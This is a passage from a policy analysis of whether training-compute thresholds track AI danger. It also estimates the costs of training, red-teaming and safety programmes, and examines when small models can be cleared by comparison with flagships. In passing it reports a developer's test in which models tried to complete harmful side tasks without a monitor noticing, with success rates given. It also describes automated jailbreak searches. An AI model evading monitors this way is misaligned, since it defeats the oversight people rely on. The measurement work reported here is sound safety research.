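Frazier and Reddie themselves expect any effective system to combine several approaches. A developer can guard a model's parameters and test whether it helps people make weapons, and an employer can check whether its hiring tool keeps rejecting qualified applicants, but neither can easily do the other's job.

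For smaller models, the rules on use will often be more demanding than the rules on models. The developer of the small illustrative model has only the lighter duties in the EU. But from December 2027, a company that builds a new triage tool on that model will have to manage the tool's risks, check its data and design it for human oversight.

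## Does training compute still predict how dangerous a model is?

Training compute could rank this year's models almost perfectly, and a threshold written into law in 2024 could still miss most of the dangerous ones. Ranking requires only that more compute brings more ability among models built at about the same time, while a fixed threshold also requires the compute needed for a given ability to stay roughly the same for years.

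Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to separate the two. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. If every developer has the same b, ranking their models by compute also ranks them by capability. If b rises each year, reaching the same capability takes less and less compute.

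Ranking models by training compute still works fairly well within a generation. When a developer does not disclose its training compute, the research group Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is tolerable when models differ by factors of ten or more. But Epoch AI calibrated the method only on efficient recent models and did not use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

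### Better algorithms

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and then tracked b among the leading models. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The small example model from the earlier sections took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a fourteenth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for heavier duties. If compute needs fell sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with that much compute after about a year and a half.

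The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found two- to sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives three- to sixtyfold. At threefold, the small model would take almost two and a half years to catch up. At sixtyfold, it would take less than eight months, and few legislatures could revise a threshold that fast.

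Smaller developers may gain less from new methods than these averages suggest. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grew with compute. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If new methods usually favour big training runs, compute will remain a better guide to how dangerous a model is than the yearly averages imply.

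That gives regulators only limited reassurance, though, because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and the extrapolation stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The small illustrative model uses 55 times that much compute, so it is large by this study's standards and would get most of the gains.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Some of a distilled model's abilities come from the compute used to train another model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress because the compute used in the final training run might not explain how capable such a model is.

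The effect of distillation alone is hard to isolate. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives the nearest figure, inferring from falling prices that a fixed budget can run the equivalent of a model nine times larger each year. Distillation is one cause of this growth, along with cheaper chips and more efficient software.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a covered model. The final version dropped this provision.

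Reinforcement learning after pre-training is a different problem, because the laws count its compute but it may barely change the total. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. If a developer could get the whole tenfold gain with that little compute, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵, but its total would still be about half the EU's threshold. Large reinforcement learning runs can take far more than 1 per cent, and the more compute developers use for them, the better the total reflects the model's performance.

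One remedy is to limit post-training compute separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, lists an agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models gain ability from inference compute, which training compute totals don't include. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, scores 2.47 on Ho and colleagues' scale at its high setting, while GPT-4.5, a much larger conventional model from the same year, scores 2.09. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about six times the EU's threshold, and thinks o4-mini probably took less than the threshold of 10²⁵. Ranking models by training compute can therefore give the wrong order of ability, even within a single year, if the models reason for different lengths of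 time.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how much less training a model could need if it used more compute when answering. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, a hundredth as much, in a model that reasons longer or tries many answers.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends a metric that includes both training and inference compute. Simply adding the two would barely change the total. The small illustrative model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so even a million tokens of reasoning would take 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about one part in 45 million of its training compute.

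Multiplying training compute by inference compute makes more sense. *Meek Models* uses the rule of thumb that halving training compute and doubling inference compute gives the same performance. By that rule, the small model reasoning for 100 times as long would match a model trained with 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. The rule must stop holding at some point, because more reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

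A legal threshold for inference would also be hard to apply. Before release, a developer knows how much compute it used for training, but customers often decide how long a model reasons and what software surrounds it. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 could build on technology that commercial providers already run. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself, and monitoring people's questions intrudes on their privacy more than monitoring a training run does. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of reasoning might need large computing clusters, which a treaty on training would already put under observation. Observing clusters would help with the attacks that need the most compute, but not with a small open-weight model on someone's own machine.

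### How many models a fixed threshold covers

As methods improve, developers can train dangerous models with less compute than a fixed threshold. Growing budgets also push more models over the threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will exceed it.

They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, with 30 to 40 per cent of it going to train models for release. They divided that share among large and small models following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range that contains 90 per cent of the runs.

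| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These figures are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover. For example, some models will never reach the EU market, and companies that modify a model may acquire duties of their own. The data also include only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low.

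Epoch AI counts 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but cannot rule out. Its newest entries date from about the middle of 2025. A count of 33 by then is consistent with a forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of that year, but is weak evidence about 2028. Counting is also getting harder because developers have stopped publishing the details needed for a direct estimate. For this reason, Epoch AI labels ten of its 33 entries speculative, including several of the newest.

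Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both forecasts extrapolate from the same database.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises as the largest training runs grow. If it covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far, it would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could update the threshold every three months and plan its staffing around a steady workload.

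The largest model with a published estimate on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A line set at a tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10²⁵, and the middle illustrative model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, would not face the heavier duties it has in the EU. If the largest training run then grew fivefold, roughly the yearly trend, the line would rise to 2.3 × 10²⁶ and the large illustrative model would also fall below it.

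A relative threshold makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, for instance because defenders have not yet seen what the newest models can do. It makes little sense for biological weapons, because a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen does not become safer when somebody trains a bigger one. Regulators' workload is a reason to raise the threshold over time, while progress in algorithms is a reason to lower it. A relative threshold addresses only the workload.

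### Would small models catch up completely?

*Meek Models* takes the argument to its limit and predicts that the advantage of the biggest spenders will eventually shrink almost to nothing. Its starting point is a scaling law for loss, a model's error in predicting text:

loss = 1070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above 1.7 by about 30 per cent. Returns diminish because each cut is smaller in absolute terms than the last.

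Imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model forever. The other spends about 3.6 times as much each year as the year before. Both benefit equally from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The formula then gives these results:

| Years | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the other's | Loss of the $1,000 model | Loss of the leader's model | Gap |
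|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little more than three years and then narrows, even though the leader's spending lead keeps growing. If this is right, compute thresholds are useful only while the largest models are clearly ahead, a period the paper calls a "governance window". After that, regulators would need much more capacity to monitor models or would have to regulate something else, such as data or research breakthroughs.

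The evidence so far is mixed. On a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have been closing in on the best models at any price. When models were grouped by number of parameters instead, the gap looked steady or even growing.

Small differences in loss can also hide large differences in what models can do. An attack on a computer network may need dozens of steps to go right. A model that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps would complete a 32-step attack about 19 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds at 99 per cent would complete it 72 per cent of the time. *Meek Models* finds the same effect in its calculations, where the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. Hacking is also a contest, and the paper accepts that small advantages can decide contests because an opponent looks for the situations a model handles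 worst.

The prediction depends most on the assumption that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. There is a limited amount to learn from that text, so different developers' models converge in capability. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data, both of which developers relied on by 2026, let a model acquire skills that are not in the text. The paper leaves open whether its conclusion would still hold for models trained with these methods.

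Gundlach's later work with Fogelson casts doubt on another of the formula's assumptions, that both developers get the same 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms. If the biggest gains come only with large amounts of compute, the $1,000 developer gets less, and the gap closes more slowly or not at all.

### How long the cheap models took

Developers' safety ratings indicate danger more directly than loss does. The table compares each company's first model in a category with the first model from its cheapest line in the same category.

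| Company and danger | First model | First model from the cheapest line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | About 17 months |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | About 12 months |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | About 5 months |

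The delays look short. If Luna used 1/167 of its flagship's training compute, the same ratio as between the small and large illustrative models, sixfold yearly progress in algorithms would take almost three years to close the gap. The cheap models may use much more training compute than that, or distillation and reinforcement learning may account for much of their performance. Neither company publishes the figures needed to tell.

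Three delays at two companies are weak evidence, and two of the delays end with the same release. The dates also depend on when companies launch products. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under its lower standard in October 2025, and its next Haiku came a year later. A small Claude model might have reached the threshold at any time in between, so the true delay could be from 5 to 17 months.

Both companies' ratings are partly precautionary, starting with Anthropic's rating of Opus 4. A company gives a precautionary rating when it can no longer rule out a danger, which may be long before the danger is real. Companies may also give such ratings more readily once they have built the safeguards, since extending existing filters to another model is easier than inventing them. If so, some of the apparent catching up comes from a change in how companies assign ratings.

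Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, which also makes its two ratings only roughly comparable. According to its *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company judged Haiku's weapons abilities from automated tests alone, without the trials with human experts and participants that it uses for frontier models.

### What defenders of compute thresholds reply

Defenders of compute thresholds can still argue that new dangers appear first in the largest models, so a threshold that covers those models gives regulators a warning before the same abilities spread. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and none of the company's cheap models has reached that level since. Anthropic's newest results also support this argument. It tested whether its models could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could not see the model's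 reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one test and Haiku 5.5 only 6 per cent, partly because Haiku often declined to try.

The reply is persuasive about general ability but less persuasive as a claim about every danger. ChatGPT agent differed in having access to a browser and other tools, and GPT-5.3-Codex was a model specialised for programming. In neither case did a bigger training run clearly produce a new danger. Flagship status is also an imperfect proxy for training compute, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose.

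Defenders of compute thresholds also point out that governments can update them, and both the EU and California have provided for this. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that Anthropic endorsed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

Regulators who update a threshold have to choose a new value, and existing proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The four treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that name a limit on training set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Lowering a threshold as algorithms improve would also subject many harmless models to regulation, and Barnett warns that it cannot go on forever. If a single consumer graphics chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model, no compute threshold would be workable. He therefore thinks a government that wanted to restrain AI for more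 than a few months would also have to restrict some research.

For now, training compute is more useful for deciding where to look for new general abilities than for identifying which models already have a known ability. A regulator could not reasonably treat a model as safe just because it falls below a compute threshold.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be training compute and dangerous-capability scores for the same models, including models trained with little compute. Researchers could then repeat Ho and colleagues' analysis with tests of hacking or virology in place of general benchmarks. They would need to know how much of each model's training data came from a larger model (distillation), and to test every model at several lengths of reasoning. A compute threshold revised on a schedule would work if compute and release date explained most of the differences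 in score, but not if distillation or reasoning time explained more. Developers already hold most of this information and could give it to a regulator in confidence.

Astra's Critical rating, from September 2026, offers a simpler test. If the delays in the table are typical, a model from the company's cheapest line should reach the same level between February 2027 and February 2028. A much longer delay would support the defenders, but their case would be weaker if the next new danger appeared first in a small model.

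## What training, running and safety testing cost at each size

Lowering a compute threshold to cover strong small models would also subject developers who spend very little on each model to the rules. A safety programme that is a minor expense for a frontier company might cost one of these developers more than the model itself. Published training costs show how much more frontier companies spend, but there is much less published data on the cost of governance, which includes testing, documentation, audits, security and legal work.

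### The final training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a training run by working out how many hours of chip time it takes and multiplying by the rent:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The table's estimates for the three illustrative models assume Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, pre-training utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent, and rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The middle estimate uses 25 per cent utilisation and $2.25 an hour.

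| Illustrative model | Chip-hours | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.8 million | $1.8 million | $0.9–4.0 million |
| Middle, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 million | $91 million | $43–202 million |
| Large, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 135 million | $303 million | $144–674 million |

The figure for the large model is consistent with other estimates for the most expensive training runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and puts the highest training cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4.

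That tenfold rise since 2023 is only about a doubling each year. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models, which counted hardware depreciation and electricity instead of rent, found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now gives 3.5-fold. The database may show slower growth because developers of the newest models publish too little for their costs to be estimated. The 3.5-fold rate is consistent with Epoch AI's other trends. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 49 per cent, which implies that costs grow about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49).

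A small model of fixed size benefits from better chips, and the compute it needs does not grow. If the rental price of compute fell in line with improvements in chip performance, the $1.8 million run would cost about $1.2 million a year later. Fixed governance costs would therefore make up a larger share of that small model's cost each year and a smaller share of a new flagship's.

### Research and staff

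A final training run follows a long series of experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only 9.6 per cent going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to smaller-scale trials, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs made up 12.3 per cent of the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research computing over a year, and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. Three companies are a small sample and the error margins are wide, but on these figures a developer's research computing costs roughly four to ten times as much as its final runs. At that ratio, research computing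 for the small illustrative model would cost $8 million to $19 million.

A company that follows others might spend less, because most research computing goes on finding out what works. It can skip many of those experiments by learning from papers, rumours or a rival's outputs. MiniMax's high share is consistent with this explanation, but Z.ai's share is not.

Epoch AI also breaks down three companies' total spending in 2025. Research computing made up 42 per cent at Anthropic, 45 per cent at MiniMax and 59 per cent at Z.ai. Staff made up 15 per cent at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai. At Anthropic, staff and all other non-computing costs made up 30 per cent. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they are based on press reports of its projections, while those for the two Chinese companies come from their filings.

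Spending by the largest developers has since grown greatly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion that quarter but still made an operating loss.

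### Running costs and prices

Epoch AI infers from Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40 per cent that the company spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 on computing to serve customers. If extra monitoring had raised that computing bill by 10 per cent, the margin would have fallen to 34 per cent.

Developers do not publish this cost for each tier, but their prices give some idea of it. The table lists the price of a million output tokens and how many output tokens a developer must sell to take in $5 million, the cost of the hypothetical compliance programme from the section on company size. The table leaves out revenue from input tokens.

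| Model | Price per million tokens written | Tokens that bring in $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 125 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 250 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 500 billion |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.50 | up to 10 trillion |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $12 | 417 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 4.2 trillion |

A start-up that competes with Luna on price would have to sell more than 4 trillion tokens to cover the cost of the programme, before paying for any chips. OpenAI can cover the same cost from sales of its whole model family.

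Competition keeps pushing these prices down. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

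*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which have prices falling by anywhere from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. It also finds that the cost of running a benchmark on the latest models has stayed flat or risen, sometimes to thousands of dollars. A developer will therefore pay much less to repeat last year's test at last year's standard, but may pay more to test a new flagship model. Even so, a few thousand dollars is a small sum beside the $1.8 million training run, so developers can probably afford automated question-and-answer tests.

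Delay could cost a small developer more than the tests do. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66 per cent in a quarter. If a start-up that expected to earn $10 million in its first three months launched a quarter late and had to cut its prices by the same percentage, the same sales would bring in $3.4 million. Benchmark costs are only a rough guide to market prices, and customers may buy more as prices fall, but a start-up with one product also has no older model to sell while it waits.

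### Which governance costs are fixed

Some governance costs hardly depend on how many people use a model, and others arise with every request.

| Cost | How often the developer pays | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and system cards | Each model or family | Number of models and jurisdictions |
| Tests by human experts, laboratory studies | Each model that might cross a danger threshold | Number of dangers, difficulty of ruling them out |
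| Automated red-teaming | Before release, then continuously | Size of the attacking and defending models |
| Independent audit | Each year, with extra reviews after big changes | Complexity of the company |
| Security | Continuously | Number of staff and sites, skill of likely thieves |
| Filters and monitoring | Every request | Traffic |
| Incident response | Every incident | Traffic and severity |

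Most of the first five rows are fixed costs, so a small developer does not pay less for having fewer customers. A virology expert, for example, charges as much to test a model with a hundred users as one with a hundred million.

The cost of auditing a developer is partly fixed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing, its staff and how it makes safety decisions, so one audit can cover every model it sells. But they warn that the findings may become misleading within days or weeks as products change. They propose periodic deep assessments, reviews after each major release or incident, and automated monitoring in between, so the developer would also pay for new work with each major release.

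They also propose four levels of assurance. The first, which matches the best current practice, would be the baseline for all frontier AI, and the second would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them, which must take more time for both the auditors and the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so their cost is unknown. Illinois's audits start only in 2028, so they have no established price either.

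Costs that grow with traffic can still be proportionally higher for small models, even though they sound fairer to small companies. If a developer runs a filter with a billion parameters over everything its model writes, the filter uses 2 × 10⁹ operations per token, at two operations per parameter. That is 12.5 per cent of the computing the small illustrative model uses to write the token, and 0.1 per cent of what the large one uses. If the filter passes 1 per cent of the text to a monitor with 100 billion parameters, the extra computing doubles, to 25 per cent for the small model and 0.2 per cent for the large one.

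The shares would be lower if measured in money, because reading text costs less than writing it. Luna's price for reading is a sixth of its price for writing. Developers can also reduce the cost by using smaller filters or by monitoring the model's internal activity, which it has already computed. Still, a developer that copies a flagship's monitoring onto a cheap model may have to raise the price noticeably, which helps explain why the cheapest model in a family may have fewer protections.

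### OpenAI's automated red-teaming

The best published figure on safety testing is the chip time that OpenAI spent on its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours. An A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP, or 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations, per second. At an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, the search comes to

700,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

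This is about 0.3 per cent of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. A start-up that had to match OpenAI's search for the small model would need computing equal to 44 per cent of the model's training compute.

The result is sensitive to the utilisation figure. Red-teaming consists mostly of generating text, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning for the same reason. At 10 per cent utilisation, the search would come to 7.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 11 per cent of the small model's training compute.

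Rent is charged by the hour, so low utilisation does not make the search cheaper. An A100's peak speed is about 0.32 times that of an H800, so 700,000 A100 hours equal about 221,000 H800 hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed for 2024 and 2025, the search would cost between $330,000 and $660,000. Even if every A100-equivalent hour cost as much as an H800 hour, the total would be at most $2.1 million.

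| Illustrative model | Final training run, middle estimate | Red-teaming at $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $1.8 million | 27% of the run |
| Middle | $91 million | 0.5% |
| Large | $303 million | 0.2% |

The expense would be negligible for OpenAI. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or $5.7 million an hour. The search would cost as much as OpenAI spends on computing in three to seven minutes.

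A start-up would probably not need all 700,000 hours. The search covered a family of three models, and attacking a smaller model takes less computing because each answer takes less computing to generate. If half the hours had gone on running a target the size of the large illustrative model, replacing that target with the small one would cut the total to about 353,000. The other half would remain, because testing a small model still requires a good attacker and a good program to judge the attacker's success.

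However, the figure excludes human testers, the engineers who fix what the search finds, and the automated attacks that OpenAI says it will keep running after release. OpenAI has also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, which improves by playing against defenders. A company without such a model must build one or buy access to something similar.

Some tests need data that is hard to buy. To predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content rules, OpenAI gave it real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use and had it write a new final answer to each. OpenAI predicted 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 answers. At that rate, a tester would need almost 1.2 million answers to expect 100 violations. At 1,000 tokens each, those answers would cost about $1,400 at Luna's price and $47,000 at Fable's, not counting the cost of reading in the conversations or grading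 the answers. A start-up could afford that, but it would not have a million user conversations with its previous model.

### The whole programme at real companies

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending does not list safety, security or legal work separately, but a given programme's cost can still be compared with the figures in the companies' accounts. The $5 million programme might consist of 15 specialists at $200,000 each and $2 million of outside tests and advice. The next table scales MiniMax's figures for the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's for the first six, up to a full year.

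| Developer, 2025 | $5 million as a share of yearly spending | As a share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax | 1.2% | 7% |
| Z.ai | 0.8% | 9% |

Both Chinese companies spent several times what they earned, so they would have to pay for the programme with investors' money, although it would be a small part of their budgets. A start-up whose only product was the small illustrative model would be in a much worse position. The programme would cost almost three times as much as the model's final training run, and more than a quarter of what the start-up spent on research computing, even if that spending came to $19 million.

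In practice, a frontier company would spend much more than $5 million, because it has more models to test and faces more determined thieves. Even if Anthropic had spent $100 million in 2025, the share would have been about 1 per cent.

### Exemptions, shared testing and concentration

Most governance costs do not shrink with the model, as people who worry about small developers argue. A developer that follows others can copy their training methods from published papers, but it has to test its own model. Low prices leave it little margin to pay for the tests, and it may need a lawyer to work out which duties apply. Governor Newsom's worry about a chilling effect on small companies was reasonable in that respect.

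However, none of the laws on models described so far requires much more than documentation from the developer of an ordinary small model, and none requires that developer to run a $5 million programme. Companies above these thresholds have already spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run, which supports the view that the burden is slight. For the large illustrative model, $5 million is 1.6 per cent of the cost of the final run and a smaller share of the cost of the research behind it. Cost is therefore a weak reason to excuse a company from testing a model of that size, even if the company's revenue is low.

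The two sides conflict over small models with dangerous abilities. Exempting all small models would leave out ones like Luna and Haiku, which their developers treat as having crossed danger thresholds, while requiring the full programme for all of them would mostly burden harmless models. The cost figures support requiring the cheap automated tests, which cost thousands of dollars, for nearly all models, and reserving laboratory studies, long searches for jailbreaks and audits for those whose first results are worrying. A start-up would then have to pay for the full programme only if its model was one of the few that needed it.

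Developers could reduce that bill by sharing tests. Ten developers that split a $5 million set of tests would pay $500,000 each, and a public institute could lend them question sets and attacking models that no single start-up could build. Whoever ran the scheme would have to keep the questions secret, and developers would still have to run the tests on their own models and fix what they found. A bigger drawback is that if the shared tests missed a weakness, it would go unnoticed at all ten companies.

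Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for auditors and would let several firms pool their expertise in one audit. More auditors should lower fees. Until then, a small developer may have to compete with OpenAI for the same few experts. Governments can also reduce paperwork by setting the same requirements. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation between states critical to reducing the burden on developers, and the three similar state laws have largely achieved that harmonisation.

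The cost of governance does little to explain why so few companies compete at the frontier. The cost of a leading training run more than triples each year, and raising several hundred million dollars for chips is a bigger obstacle for a newcomer than paying for a safety team. The concern that governance costs limit competition is more serious for cheap models. A company with a flagship model has already paid for its safety framework, the models it uses to attack its own in tests, and its lawyers, so adding a small model costs it little. An independent developer must pay for all of these to sell one product at a tenth of Terra's price. Heavy duties on small models could therefore leave that market to the companies that also sell the biggest ones, which is a good reason to base those duties on test results and to subsidise the tests.

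### What would settle the question

Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by recording governance costs separately for each model, including staff hours, chip time, payments to outside testers, and the computing power filters use per million tokens. They should separate work the law requires from work they would do anyway, because meeting the requirements in a bank's security questionnaire may take as much work as complying with a statute. Regulators could collect the figures in confidence and publish averages by company size.

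Some of this information may become public without a new law. Stock-market filings have been Epoch AI's best source on computing costs, and more AI companies are preparing to list their shares. From 2028, the fees for Illinois's audits will show what audits cost, which is one of the largest unknowns. If those fees and the costs of testing come to less than 1 or 2 per cent of total spending at the smallest companies the laws cover, it will be hard to argue that the duties threaten them. It would support the opposite view if independent developers gave up on small models after new duties took effect while large companies' cheap tiers kept growing, provided that falling prices had not already driven the independent developers out.

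## Can a smaller model be cleared by comparison with a larger one?

If a company already sells a flagship model that cannot do something dangerous, it can conclude that a cheaper, weaker model cannot do it either, and skip the most expensive tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both reasoned this way in 2026.

### What the inference needs

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The flagship's ability is below the danger threshold.
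2. The smaller model's ability is no greater than the flagship's.
3. Therefore the smaller model's ability is below the threshold.

The logic is valid, so any mistake must come from the premises. Testers can easily get the first premise wrong, because test results are only a lower bound on ability. If they underestimate the flagship, they repeat the mistake for every model they clear by comparison with it.

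The second premise has to hold for the skill in question. A lower average score isn't enough, because a small model trained heavily on protein data could be good at predicting proteins and poor at everything else.

The meaning of "no greater" is also unclear when one model is much cheaper. Suppose Terra could complete a certain attack in 20 per cent of attempts and Luna in 5 per cent. If Luna costs a tenth as much and the attempts are equally long, an attacker could make ten attempts with Luna for the price of one with Terra. If the ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts help an attacker who can quickly tell which one worked, as a hacker usually can. They help much less in biology, where checking one answer may take weeks in a laboratory. Evaluators should therefore compare hacking ability at equal cost as well as per attempt.

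Small errors matter less when the flagship is far below the threshold. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, a model must pick out the one protein in five that binds to a target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports that the July version of Sol scored 7.6 per cent, against a cutoff of 30 per cent. Luna would have to score about four times as high as Sol to reach the cutoff. Sol came much closer to the cutoff on the virus-packaging test, so a small model only slightly better than expected could cross it.

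### When the flagship has crossed the threshold

If the flagship is above the threshold, a smaller, weaker model could be on either side of it. The developer has to test the smaller model or treat it as dangerous too.

| Threshold | Larger model | Its status | What follows for the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol | Below | Terra and Luna are below |
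| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol | Above | Nothing |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | Above | Nothing |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (new weapons) | Opus 5.5 | Below | Haiku 5.5 is below |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (known weapons) | Opus 5 | Treated as above | Nothing |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Opus 5.5 | Below | Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are below |

A developer in this position can compare its model with a different one. For example, OpenAI could compare a small GPT-6 model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it found to be below Critical. That would work only if the new model was no better at hacking than Sol, and cheap models often match flagships that are a year old or less. The inference therefore becomes less useful as flagships cross more thresholds. If a future Opus model reached CB-2, Anthropic could not use it to clear the next Haiku.

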